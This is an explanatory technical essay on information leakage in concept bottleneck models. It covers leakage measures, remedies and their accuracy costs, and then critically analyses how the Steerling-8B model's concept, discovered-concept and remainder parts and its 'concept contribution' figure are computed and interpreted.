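*I*(*ĉ_i*; *y*) − *I*(*c_i*; *y*) = *I*(*ĉ_i*; *y* | *c_i*) − *I*(*c_i*; *y* | *ĉ_i*)

The first term on the right is leakage in that unit. The second is information that the label has and the unit lost, for instance because the detector makes mistakes. A unit that leaks half a bit and loses half a bit therefore scores zero. Measuring one unit at a time can also miss the cat-and-dog case, where the information is in the difference between two scores. The whole-layer measure catches the leakage in both cases, but it misses information that another label in *c* already provides. For example, if the "has wings" unit also carries beak colour, and beak colour is one of the labels in *c*, conditioning on *c* hides the leak. The interconcept measure is designed to detect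 such leaks.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler score that doesn't require entropies. It trains two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one using the true labels and the other using the model's activations. The score is the gap between their F1 scores, with negative gaps counted as zero, averaged over ℓ from one concept to all of them and scaled. A score near 1 indicates heavy leakage. Because both classifiers are linear, the score captures only leakage that a linear predictor could use, which is arguably the right standard when the model's own predictor is linear.

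Almudévar and colleagues use a stricter quantity, *I*(*z_j*; *x* | *c_j*), where *z_j* is the activation of unit *j*. It measures all the information the unit carries about the input beyond its own label *c_j*, whether or not that information helps to predict the answer. If a "has wings" unit also encoded the brightness of the photograph, and brightness didn't help to identify species, the unit would score zero on the label-based measures but above zero on this one. This measure is better for finding out what a unit stands for, but less useful for explaining why the model gave its answer, because it includes much information that is irrelevant to the answer.

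### Why leakage inflates the explained share

Any extra information that leaks into a labelled unit is counted as part of the labelled concept. One of Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial datasets shows how large this effect can be. It has two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, and guessing gives about 60% accuracy. A network using the features reached 99.3%, a predictor using the true concept labels reached 74.5%, and one using the model's concept scores reached 95.9%. Completeness is therefore (95.9 − 60) / (99.3 − 60), or about 91%, when calculated with the scores, but only about 37% with the labels. Someone who saw only the 91% figure would think the three concepts explained nearly the whole task.

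The higher figure depends on how the concept scores are represented, as well as on the concepts themselves. When Mahinpei and colleagues passed the same scores through a sigmoid, keeping the concepts and labels unchanged, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.5%, which would lower the completeness to about 75%.

Shares of the output score are inflated in the same way. In the example of the two winged species, the "has wings" probabilities of 0.81 and 0.93 correspond to logits of 1.45 and 2.59. If the predictor multiplies this logit by 2 when it scores the second species, the unit contributes 2.9 to that score for a bird of the first species and 5.2 for a bird of the second. A breakdown of the output credits both amounts to "has wings", although the birds are equally winged and the difference of 2.3 reflects only their species. A stricter method would replace each activation with its average over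 all inputs that have the same label. "Has wings" would then be credited with 4.0 in both cases, and the remaining −1.1 or +1.1 would count as leakage.

Leaked information also helps researchers rebuild a hidden state from soft concept activations, which raises the share of variance reconstructed. Deleting a unit removes both what its name describes and whatever leaked into it, so the whole change in behaviour looks like the effect of the concept. These measurements cannot separate the concept from the leaked information without the true labels, or at least a second set of labels that the model was not trained on.

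### What the remedies cost

Havasi and colleagues compared several remedies on the bird data. Their measure of concept accuracy is strict, because a photograph counts as correct only if the model gets all 112 concepts right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
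| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never got all the concepts right but identified 82.1% of the birds. Training the parts independently removes the training pressure to pass unlabelled information through the concepts, but lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points compared with the best joint model.

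The hard model trains its predictor on the true yes-or-no labels. At test time, it draws 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts according to the encoder's probabilities, makes a prediction from each set, and averages the predictions. This preserves the encoder's uncertainty (a concept with a probability of 0.6 is true in about 60% of the draws), but the predictor can't learn to use extra information encoded in the exact probabilities, because it never sees them in training. The hard model's accuracy was three points below that of the best soft model. This gap slightly understates the loss from using hard concepts, because the hard models predicted species with a two-layer network and the soft ones with a linear layer. The two-layer network may account for some of the hard model's accuracy, and it is harder to interpret.

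Havasi and colleagues argue that hard models lose accuracy on these data because they predict each concept separately. If a bird's wing is either black or brown, separate draws will sometimes make it both. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another and gives each step the values already drawn, so it can learn which combinations occur. This narrowed the gap to one point, but they report that training took roughly five times as long as for the soft models. When they corrected concepts by hand, the hard models improved, while the sequential and joint soft models still got species wrong with every concept corrected, because each correction erased leaked information that their predictors relied on.

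Almudévar and colleagues' remedy, the minimal concept-bottleneck model, keeps soft units but penalises them for differing between inputs that share a label. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the activation and a fixed target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation. In the wings example, the penalty pulls the logits 1.45 and 2.59 towards the same target. Even if the gap between them stayed at 1.14, one noisy reading would identify the species only about seven times in ten. Editing is also simpler, because "yes" has a definite value and there is no need to use a percentile from the training data.

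A model with no leakage and no side channel has no information about the answer beyond what the labels contain, so how much accuracy it loses depends mostly on how good the concept list is. With all 112 bird concepts, which Havasi and colleagues consider a complete set, the best leak-resistant model lost about one point. The loss is much larger with 22 concepts, which is a reason to tolerate leakage.

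### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that concept lists are normally incomplete and that a model limited to the listed concepts will be too inaccurate for anyone to want. On the bird data with 22 concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73.3% correctly and detected the 22 concepts almost equally well (a mean AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%).

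He splits each concept's representation into a part *C̄_i*, which changes when a user edits the concept, and a remainder *R_i*, and calls leakage benign if two conditions hold. First, the remainders *R* together must supply the information about the answer that the labels lack: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). Second, the editable part must contribute about as much as the true concept would: *I*(*Y*; *C̄_i* | *R_i*, *Ĉ*_−i) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C_i* | *C*_−i), where −i means all the other concepts. The "has wings" unit from the opening example fails because it is a single number, so correcting it to a clean "yes" also erases the species information.

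To get benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts are replaced with their true values during training. The model then learns to use corrected concepts and to keep the extra information where corrections won't destroy it. He concedes that some leaky models barely respond to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, but the same designs responded well when trained with the added term. The term increased training time for one of them by only about 10%.

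He also checked whether the leaky model still uses the concepts. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in its predictor with those of the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting point and 2.0 for a leaky model trained without the extra term. This is good evidence that the model uses the 22 concepts sensibly, but much weaker evidence of how far its answers depend on them, because five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The overlap also doesn't explain the 26 points of extra accuracy.

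Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems wrong for a hard bottleneck, because its yes-or-no concepts completely determine its answer, even if the answer is often bad. They fail to explain the true species, but that is a different problem from failing to explain the prediction. His practical point still holds. Many users would prefer a model that is right 73% of the time for partly stated reasons to one that is right 48% of the time for stated reasons. They can still correct the more accurate model's concepts, though they shouldn't credit the labelled concepts with the whole 73%.

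Some of what the measures count as leakage is uncertainty about the concept itself. Suppose photographs of one species often show the bird from the front, with its wings barely visible. An encoder whose score reflected only its confidence that wings were present would give "has wings" a lower probability for those pictures, and a predictor could use this to guess the species. *I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) would then be above zero. The scores of 0.81 and 0.93 could have arisen this way, and the formula does not distinguish this case from one where the score carries other information about the species. A partial check is whether the scores are calibrated, that is, whether wings are present in 81% of the pictures scored 0.81. In the example they are present in all of them, so the lower score is at least underconfident.

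Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the gap between soft and hard concepts as a warning sign. If a model does much better with soft scores, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, as with the missing 4s and 5s, or too coarse. An expert could split coarse concepts into more specific ones, which would turn some of the leakage into labelled concepts. This is slower than leaving the leakage in place, but it is the only one of these responses that genuinely raises the explained share.

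## Separate channels for what the labels miss

Unlabelled information is less likely to end up in the labelled units if it has its own channel. Generative models need such a channel anyway, because no practical list of labelled concepts covers everything in a sentence or a picture.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes text classifiers and text generators built around a concept layer. Only the generators needed an unlabelled path. ChatGPT proposed 216 concepts for AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes. The classifier that used only these concepts classified 94.5% of test stories correctly, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, the concept classifier used 476 concepts and scored 99.3%, compared with 99.2% for the fine-tuned model.

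Some of this accuracy comes from how Sun and colleagues labelled the training texts. They set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a class other than the text's, so the labels contain information about the text's class. Without this step, accuracy was 90.1% on AG News and 98.3% on DBpedia, which is still high for a model with no side channel.

Switching off the concept "overpriced" in one of these classifiers changed its predictions for 2,726 Yelp test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews described something as overpriced.

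The AG News generator has only four labelled concepts, one for each class: world, sport, business and technology. If the openings "The goalkeeper saved the" and "The sprinter broke the" had the same four concept readings, a model that used only those readings would have to give both the same probabilities for the next word. A longer list of concepts would help the model distinguish them, but it would also need to keep track of grammar, spelling and names from two sentences earlier.

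In 2022, Sawada and Nakamura combined labelled concepts with unsupervised ones, and in 2023 Zabounidis and colleagues tested ways to disentangle labelled concepts from a remainder that carries other information. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (2024) extended this approach from classifiers to generators, adding an unlabelled channel for whatever the concepts leave out.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained their remainder after the concepts. The generators in this section mostly train both paths together, so the unlabelled path can learn information that the concepts could have represented. Their designers therefore add a loss meant to keep the two paths separate.

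### Proteins and news stories

A protein is a chain of amino acids, so a language model can treat it as text with a very small vocabulary. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden amino acids. The models have 718 labelled concepts, including a protein's molecular weight, how strongly it repels water, and the organism it comes from.

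The network produces one hidden state for the whole protein and another for each position in the chain. It predicts the 718 concept values from the whole-protein state and multiplies each value by a learned vector, which gives the labelled part, *z*. A separate network turns the hidden state at position *i* into an unlabelled part, *u_i*. The last layer is linear, so the logits for position *i* are

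logits_*i* = *W_z* *z* + *W_u* *u_i*

The first term is the same at every position. Raising a concept such as water repellence can make certain amino acids more likely throughout the protein, but all differences between positions have to come from the unlabelled part. The concepts can therefore affect the protein as a whole without explaining anything about the order of its amino acids.

Training penalises the cosine similarity between the two parts to keep them separate. This similarity is zero when two vectors are at right angles. Ismail and colleagues say that the penalty encourages separation but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the labelled vector is always (*a*, 0) and the unlabelled one (0, *a*). They are at right angles for every value of *a*, yet both contain the exact value of *a*.

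The models predict proteins about as well as comparable ones. Perplexity, a common measure of this, is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On 10,000 antibodies, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 2.50, against 3.01 for ESM2, a standard protein model of the same size. Compared with models that were trained on the same data and received concept values as an extra input, it did better at 24 million parameters (4.29 against 4.57) but worse at 150 million (3.20 against 2.62). Edits to the concept layer changed the properties of generated proteins about three times as much as edits to those extra inputs did, so the labelled concepts do affect the output despite the side channel.

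Sun and colleagues separate the channels more aggressively. Their generator passes the hidden state of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, through a concept layer and an unlabelled layer in parallel. A linear layer then computes token logits from both outputs. During training, they add a linear classifier that learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer's output. They train the unlabelled layer to push the classifier's predictions towards equal probability for every concept. They discard the classifier after training.

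To test steering, they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100-token texts without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the texts matched the chosen concept. The next table compares the generator with and without the separation training. "Detection" is how often the concept layer correctly identifies the concept in an existing text.

| Dataset | Concepts | Detection, without | Detection, with | Steering, without | Steering, with |
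|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp | 2 | 98.3% | 98.6% | 69% | 95% |
| AG News | 4 | 94.2% | 94.4% | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 21% | 76% |

On DBpedia without separation, the concept layer identified the topic of a text almost perfectly, but setting a topic by hand produced the right kind of text only 21% of the time. Most of the information about topic was evidently reaching the output through the unlabelled layer. Sun and colleagues describe steering without separation as close to random, which seems right for SST2. But random guessing would give about 25% on AG News and 7% on DBpedia, so the concepts did have some influence on both.

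Separation raised the perplexity of the generated text by 7% or less on three of the datasets, but nearly doubled it on SST2, from 59 to 116. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can detect, though this limitation matters less because the layer that computes the logits is linear too. Even with perfect separation, the labelled concepts would determine only the topic or the sentiment, and the rest of each sentence would still come from unlabelled units.

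### The three parts of Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has far more labelled concepts (33,732), along with 101,196 discovered concepts. Guide Labs chose three discovered concepts for each labelled one after finding that five gave no measurable improvement in a smaller model. The underlying model is a transformer with 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per token. It generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next token.

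An ordinary model would pass its last hidden state *h* straight to the output head. Steerling-8B first has two small networks, called heads, score the concepts:

*k* = σ(*f*(*h*)), *u* = σ(*g*(*h*))

The head *f* gives every labelled concept an activation between 0 and 1, and *g* does the same for the discovered concepts. Each concept also has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, *K_i* for a labelled concept and *U_j* for a discovered one. The model multiplies each vector by its activation and adds them up:

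*k̂* = Σ *k_i* *K_i*, *û* = Σ *u_j* *U_j*

So if "legal text" has an activation of 0.8, it contributes 80% of its vector to *k̂*. What the two sums fail to reproduce becomes the remainder, *ε*, and the output head receives the total, *h̄*:

*ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The output head is linear, so each logit splits exactly into a labelled part, a discovered part and a remainder:

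ℓ_y = *k̂* · *W_y* + *û* · *W_y* + *ε* · *W_y*

Guide Labs build the vectors for all 101,196 discovered concepts from 256 shared vectors, which takes about 27 million parameters instead of the roughly 414 million needed to store them separately. Each *U_j* is a weighted sum of these 256 vectors, so *û* stays within a 256-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, however many discovered concepts are active. Any part of *h* outside this subspace must be in *k̂* or *ε*.

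### Why the remainder means that nothing is blocked

The definition of *ε* has a consequence that is easy to miss. If we substitute it into the formula for *h̄*, *k̂* and *û* cancel:

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + (*h* − *k̂* − *û*) = *h*

When the trained model runs normally, the concept module divides *h* into parts and labels some of them, without filtering anything out. The output head therefore receives exactly the same vector, and produces the same logits, as it would without the module.

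Guide Labs note this identity when they compare versions of the model with and without *ε*. Elsewhere they write that the architecture forces every prediction through a concept representation, which is true only if that representation includes the remainder.

The split would be just as exact if the concept vectors were random. *k̂* and *û* would then be meaningless, but *ε* would make up the difference, so the three contributions would still add up to the logit. Exactness is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good. Judging them requires measuring how much ends up in each part and whether the parts overlap.

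The identity also means that an edit to a concept's activation takes effect only if the program keeps *ε* at its value from before the edit. Suppose "legal text" has an activation of 0.8 on some token, and the dot product of its vector with the output weights for "court" is 2.5. The concept then contributes 2.0 to the logit for "court". A user who wants less legal language sets the activation to 0, which removes 0.8*K_i* from *k̂*. If the program then recomputes *ε* from its definition, *ε* grows by 0.8*K_i*, *h̄* still equals *h*, and the logit doesn't change. If the program keeps the old *ε*, the logit falls by 2.0.

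Even then, "court" may still be likely if *û* or *ε* also carries information about legal language, as in the DBpedia generator without separation.

An earlier description of the design left out *ε*. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), a post that Guide Labs published in December 2025, gave the model as *h̄* = *k̂* + *û*. The post reported cutting the direct path from the hidden state to the logits, and proposed steering the model by setting activations to zero or rescaling them. In that version, the output head would receive only what the concepts can build, and an edit would take effect immediately. The design may have changed after the post, or the post may have simplified it. Either way, its claim that predictions must go through concepts doesn't apply to the model with *ε*. Guide Labs kept *ε* because smaller models performed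 worse without it.

The version without *ε* would also have an unlabelled path, because *û* has no labels. In the post, "residual" means the discovered part, *û*, but in the later report it means *ε*, so a statement about the residual in one document may not apply to the other.

### What the losses ask of each part

Since the architecture blocks nothing, the training has to push information into the right parts. Guide Labs add four losses together with equal weight:

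*L* = *L_LM* + *L_concept* + *L_rec* + *L_indep*

The first, *L_LM*, is the usual error in predicting masked tokens. The other three shape the concepts.

The concept loss has to work with coarse labels. They apply to chunks of text, usually about 150 tokens for web pages and 256 for mathematics and code, and state only that a concept appears somewhere in the chunk. The model therefore combines its activations for a concept *c* over all tokens *t* into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

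*P_c* = 1 − Π (1 − *k_c,t*)

The loss compares *P_c* with the chunk's label. If the label is "yes", one token with an activation of 99% is enough to make the loss small, regardless of the other tokens' activations. If the concept has no label in that chunk, nearly all the activations must be tiny. An activation of 1% on each of 150 tokens would give a *P_c* of 78%, and to keep *P_c* below 5%, the activations must average about 0.03%.

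This has two drawbacks. First, the loss doesn't specify which token should activate the concept. "Legal text" could respond only to the commas in a contract and still have a low loss, although anyone reading the model's explanation token by token would find that odd. Second, Guide Labs describe the labels as positive-only, meaning that a missing label doesn't prove the concept is absent, but the formula treats it as absent. The loss therefore trains the model to miss concepts wherever the labelling missed them.

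The reconstruction loss tells the discovered concepts what to represent. It takes the true labels, adds up the vectors of the concepts that are present to get *k̂_GT* (GT stands for "ground truth"), and subtracts the result from the hidden state:

*û_GT* = *h* − *k̂_GT*

*L_rec* is the average squared distance between *û* and this target over the masked tokens, and it updates only the head for discovered concepts. The labels cover whole chunks, so *k̂_GT* is presumably the same for every token in a chunk. If so, the target for *û* includes all the differences between tokens in the same chunk, much as the unlabelled part of the protein model has to account for the order of the amino acids.

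Guide Labs note that *ε* is zero when *û* matches its target. This also requires *k̂* to equal *k̂_GT*. Otherwise, a perfect match gives

*ε* = *h* − *k̂* − (*h* − *k̂_GT*) = *k̂_GT* − *k̂*

The remainder would then be exactly the parts of the labelled concepts that the first head got wrong. For example, if that head missed "legal text" in a contract, the legal content would move into *ε* and reach the output without a label. *ε* may therefore contain things that people could have named.

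### Keeping the discovered concepts separate

The fourth loss is meant to stop *û* from repeating what *k̂* already says. For a batch of *B* tokens, let Φ be the table of all the *k̂* vectors and Ψ the table of all the *û* vectors, after subtracting the average from each column. With *d* = 4,096, the loss is

*L_indep* = ‖Ψᵀ Φ‖² / (*d*² (*B* − 1))

The product Ψᵀ Φ measures how strongly each entry of *û* varies with each entry of *k̂*, and the loss adds up the squares of these values. Unlike cosine similarity, the loss detects the dependence in the earlier example, where one vector is (*a*, 0) and the other is (0, *a*). The first entry of one rises and falls with the second entry of the other, so the loss is above zero.

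The measure still misses nonlinear relationships. Suppose an entry of *k̂* is *a* and an entry of *û* is *a*², where *a* is distributed symmetrically around zero. The two entries are uncorrelated, so the loss is zero even though *a* determines *a*².

Guide Labs argue that a linear measure is the right one because the output head is linear. This is a good argument for attribution, because if the loss were zero, the labelled and discovered contributions to any logit would be uncorrelated. It is weaker for edits, because someone who removes a concept wants to know that no trace of it remains in *û*, linear or nonlinear.

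The size of the loss is also hard to interpret. It isn't a percentage and has no upper limit. Halving every entry of *û* would cut the loss to a quarter without making the parts any more independent, and a larger batch raises the loss if the parts overlap. The loss is mainly useful for comparing versions of the same model under the same conditions.

### From true labels to predicted ones

The losses stay much the same for most of training, but the input to the output head changes. The next table summarises the two stages.

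| | Pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.2 trillion | 150 billion |
| How often *k̂_GT* replaces *k̂* | 100%, falling to 50% | 50%, falling to 0% |
| How often *û_GT* replaces *û* | 100%, falling to 50% | never |
| Dropout on *ε* | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Labelled concepts per token | 16 or no limit | at most 32 |
| Discovered concepts per token | no limit | at most 128 |
| Share of tokens masked | centred on 20%, rising to 80% | anywhere from 5% to 95% |

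(Guide Labs' two lists of settings disagree about the limit on labelled concepts in pretraining.)

Replacing predicted values with true ones during training is called teacher forcing. It helps early in training, when the concept heads are unreliable and would hold back the rest of the model. True labels also limit leakage, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. But a language model trained only on true labels would not have learned to work with predicted concepts, which it has to use when there are no labels. Guide Labs therefore start with true labels and phase them out.

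Steerling-8B moves from something like independent training to something like joint training, which earlier work associates with much heavier leakage. None of Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics measures leakage, so it is unclear how much leakage these last steps add. Guide Labs did find a reason to delay the switch. In a test with a model of over a billion parameters, letting teacher forcing fall to zero during pretraining didn't change language performance, but a rating of how well concept vectors matched their names was about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. The rating didn't fall when Steerling-8B made the same switch later, in mid-training.

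Dropout on *ε* randomly sets part of the remainder to zero during training, so the model makes worse predictions whenever *ε* holds something important. This is useful because it breaks the identity *h̄* = *h*. If the identity always held, *ε* would cancel any change in *k̂* or *û*, and *L_LM* would be the same however well the heads described *h*. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 makes predictions suffer more when information is left in the remainder. Dropout is off in ordinary use, so the model then has all of *ε*.

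The limits on active concepts make explanations shorter and easier to read, but do not themselves simplify *h*. With at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts active, out of nearly 135,000, each logit splits into no more than 160 concept contributions plus the remainder. The limits also work against the dropout. When a labelled concept falls outside the top 32, its contribution moves, by definition, from *k̂* into *ε*. Training can adjust the remaining concepts to compensate.

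### A late loss of separation

The independence loss stayed close to zero for about the first two-thirds of pretraining. It then rose sharply to a peak of around 2.7, and was 1.907 in the final pretrained model. The labelled and discovered parts had started to carry overlapping information.

Guide Labs explained the rise by comparing its timing with the training schedules. By then, most of the model's input was masked, and teacher forcing had fallen to its minimum for the labelled part and well below its starting value for the discovered part. The output head therefore relied more on predicted concepts while the model had less context to predict them from. This explanation is plausible, but timing alone can't show how much each change contributed. The smaller test models had shown no sign of the problem.

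The repair in mid-training was to split the independence loss into two terms, each with half the original weight:

½ *L_indep*(*û*, *k̂*) + ½ *L_indep*(*ε*, *k̂*)

The new second term penalises overlap between the labelled concepts and the remainder, which the original loss did not. After mid-training, the independence loss between *k̂* and *û* was 1.546, a drop of 19%.

Guide Labs credit the new penalty, but other changes could also have lowered the figure. Their smaller models had a final stage that limited the number of active concepts, switched to predicted concepts and lowered the learning rate, and this stage cut the independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10. Mid-training included the same changes, so the 19% drop is weak evidence that the new term had much effect. The loss also remains well above its level in the first two-thirds of pretraining. The reported figure compares only *k̂*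 with *û*, so it doesn't show whether the remainder became more independent of the labelled concepts, which was the purpose of the second term.

### Steering and benchmark results

The pretrained model also responded poorly to steering. Guide Labs steer by adding a multiple of the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers before the concept module, rather than by editing activations in the module. This changes *h* itself, so *ε* can't cancel the change as it could cancel an edited activation.

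A language model rated the text generated for 72 concepts on two scales from 0 to 2. Steered text scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for quality. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead expressed the concept slightly less (0.91) but produced much better text (1.59). Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered towards them. Having a vector for every concept was evidently not enough to make the model steerable, which Guide Labs attribute to the model never having been steered during training.

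They therefore added four short steering phases near the start of mid-training, using about 400 million tokens labelled individually instead of in chunks. During these phases, they added a concept's vector at the tokens that express it. One loss rewarded the model for activating that concept, and another for giving a high probability to words that are unusually common in texts about it.

After mid-training, the steered model scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. The harmonic mean of these scores is 1.148, just below the 1.156 that prompting achieved with the pretrained model. The steering phases may not account for most of the improvement from mid-training. In a shorter experiment that compared mid-training with and without them, they raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, though they raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14.

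On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, ahead of LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Guide Labs says this is within about 10% of the average for six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. However, all six date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far weaker than today's leading models.

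## Share of the output score in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs measure how much Steerling-8B relies on its concepts by calculating the share of each output score that comes from them. They call this share the concept contribution and report 87.6% for the model after mid-training. The figure combines labelled and discovered concepts, so it does not measure the share that human-labelled concepts explain.

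### From a logit to a percentage

Each of Steerling-8B's logits is the sum of a part from labelled concepts, ℓ_k = *k̂* · *W_y*, a part from discovered concepts, ℓ_u = *û* · *W_y*, and a remainder, ℓ_ε = *ε* · *W_y*. If these are 3, 4 and 1, the logit is 8 and the two kinds of concept together supply 7/8 of it.

Dividing by the logit stops making sense when the parts have opposite signs. If they are 6, −5 and 1, the logit is 2, and the labelled part alone would be 300% of it. Guide Labs therefore take absolute values:

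concept contribution = (|ℓ_k| + |ℓ_u|) / (|ℓ_k| + |ℓ_u| + |ℓ_ε|)

The result is always between 0 and 1. Guide Labs calculates it for each prediction on a held-out validation set, then averages the values.

The formula for Steerling-8B adds up the concepts' contributions within each part before taking the absolute value. Two labelled concepts that contribute +3 and −3 therefore count as 0, but would count as 6 in the formula Bhan and colleagues use for CT-CBM. The Steerling-8B formula still favours the concepts over the remainder, because it takes separate absolute values for the labelled and discovered parts. Since |ℓ_k| + |ℓ_u| is never smaller than |ℓ_k + ℓ_u|, this can raise the concepts' share but never lower it.

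The average also doesn't show how much the share varies between tokens. An average of 87.6% could mean that the share is close to 87.6% on every token, or that it is 95% on four-fifths of tokens and 58% on the rest. Checking a particular answer therefore requires the figure for that answer.

### The reported values

*Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs' February 2026 post announcing the model, reports that over 84% of the "token-level contribution" on a validation set comes from the concept module. The technical report gives 85.1% after pretraining and 87.6% after mid-training. Guide Labs made all of these measurements itself, and no outside group appears to have replicated them.

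The post describes a model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which is also the total for pretraining and mid-training. "Over 84%" and 87.6% may therefore both be results for the same model. If they are, Guide Labs probably changed the validation text or the calculation between February and June. The post gives no formula, so it's hard to tell.

Most of the increase came during pretraining, when the share dipped slightly and then climbed from 62% to 85%. Guide Labs point out that the share rose while the output head came to depend more on predicted concepts and less on true labels. Mid-training added 2.5 percentage points, which cut the remainder's share by about a sixth, from 14.9% to 12.4%.

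It is unclear which change in mid-training increased the concepts' contribution. Guide Labs tripled the dropout on the remainder to push more of the prediction into the concepts, but changed several other settings at the same time. Its smaller models had the higher dropout throughout training. Their final training stage included some of the same other changes and moved the concepts' contribution by at most two points. The extra dropout may explain some of the increase in Steerling-8B, but the increase is small.

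### The missing share for labelled concepts

A concept contribution of about 87.6% is compatible with almost any share for the labelled concepts, because it combines labelled and discovered concepts. Suppose the labelled part of a logit is 1, the discovered part is 6 and the remainder is 1. The concept contribution is 7/8, or 87.5%, and the labelled concepts supply 12.5% of the logit. Swapping the labelled and discovered values leaves the concept contribution at 87.5% but raises the labelled share to 75%.

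Guide Labs does not appear to have published the labelled share. The chart caption in the release post and the results tables in the technical report give only the combined figure. Anyone with the model could easily calculate the labelled share by dividing |ℓ_k| by the same total.

Guide Labs' definition of an inherently interpretable model is a good reason to want this number. One condition, called coverage, is that the variables used in an explanation account for at least a minimum fraction of the prediction. Another is that each variable has a description that accurately tells a person what it encodes. A discovered concept's contribution meets the coverage condition but not the description condition until someone names the concept and checks the name.

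*Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026) reports an outside test of the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Labelled concepts accounted for 7–18% at each token, and discovered concepts made up the majority. Morishige summarises this as labelled concepts explaining around 10% of the model's full internal state.

Morishige's percentages are a useful hint, but they probably shouldn't be read as the labelled share of the output score. Morishige doesn't show how they were calculated. They may compare the activations of labelled and discovered concepts without accounting for how strongly each concept affects a logit. If all 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts that can be active at a token had the same activation, the labelled ones would make up 20% of the total, regardless of their effect on the output. The comparison also seems to leave out the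 remainder.

The test also used complete text, whereas the reconstruction loss applies only at masked positions. The balance between labelled and discovered concepts could be quite different at the positions where the model makes predictions. The sample was very small, a single six-word sentence.

A worked example in the technical report suggests that individual concepts contribute little. A user asks a version of the model trained to follow instructions whether to put all their savings into one stock. For one passage of the answer, Guide Labs list five of the top contributing concepts:

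| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Risk and Danger | 0.017 |
| Investing and Capital Markets | 0.011 |
| Retail Speculative Trading | 0.0094 |
| Small Number Representations | 0.0085 |
| Second-Person Address | 0.0064 |

The example doesn't state the units. If these are fractions of the total, the five concepts together supply about 5% of it. If they are amounts added to logits, even the largest, 0.017, raises a token's odds by less than 2%. The concepts' names fit the question well, but most of the output score must come from many other concepts or from the remainder.

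### Contributions that cancel

Taking absolute values keeps the share between 0 and 1, but it can make the concepts look more important than they are. In the earlier example, labelled concepts contribute +6, discovered concepts −5 and the remainder +1. The formula gives (6 + 5) / (6 + 5 + 1) = 11/12, or 92%, but the logit is 2 and the remainder supplies half of it. If we add the two concept parts before taking the absolute value, the concepts' share is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

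The gap can be larger. If the labelled part is +50, the discovered part is −50 and the remainder is +5, the concept contribution is 100/105, or 95%, even though the labelled and discovered parts cancel and the logit equals the remainder.

This kind of cancellation could easily arise because Guide Labs train the discovered concepts to match what is left of *h* after subtracting the true labelled concepts. If the logit is 2 and the true labels contribute 6, the target for the discovered part is −4, which cancels most of the labelled contribution. If the discovered concepts overshoot slightly and contribute −5, the remainder has to be +1, as in the example above.

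The independence loss discourages some of this cancellation, but it first subtracts the average of each part, so it does not penalize cancellation that is the same for every token. The loss was also far from zero in the finished model.

The concept contribution was still increasing when the independence loss rose late in pretraining. Part of the increase in contribution could therefore come from more cancellation between ℓ_k and ℓ_u, but it could equally come from concepts that described *h* better. Guide Labs could distinguish these explanations by also reporting the share with |ℓ_k + ℓ_u| in place of |ℓ_k| + |ℓ_u|. If the two shares were close, cancellation would not be a serious concern.

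### Contributions that don't affect the choice

The formula applies to one token's logit at a time, but the model's token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

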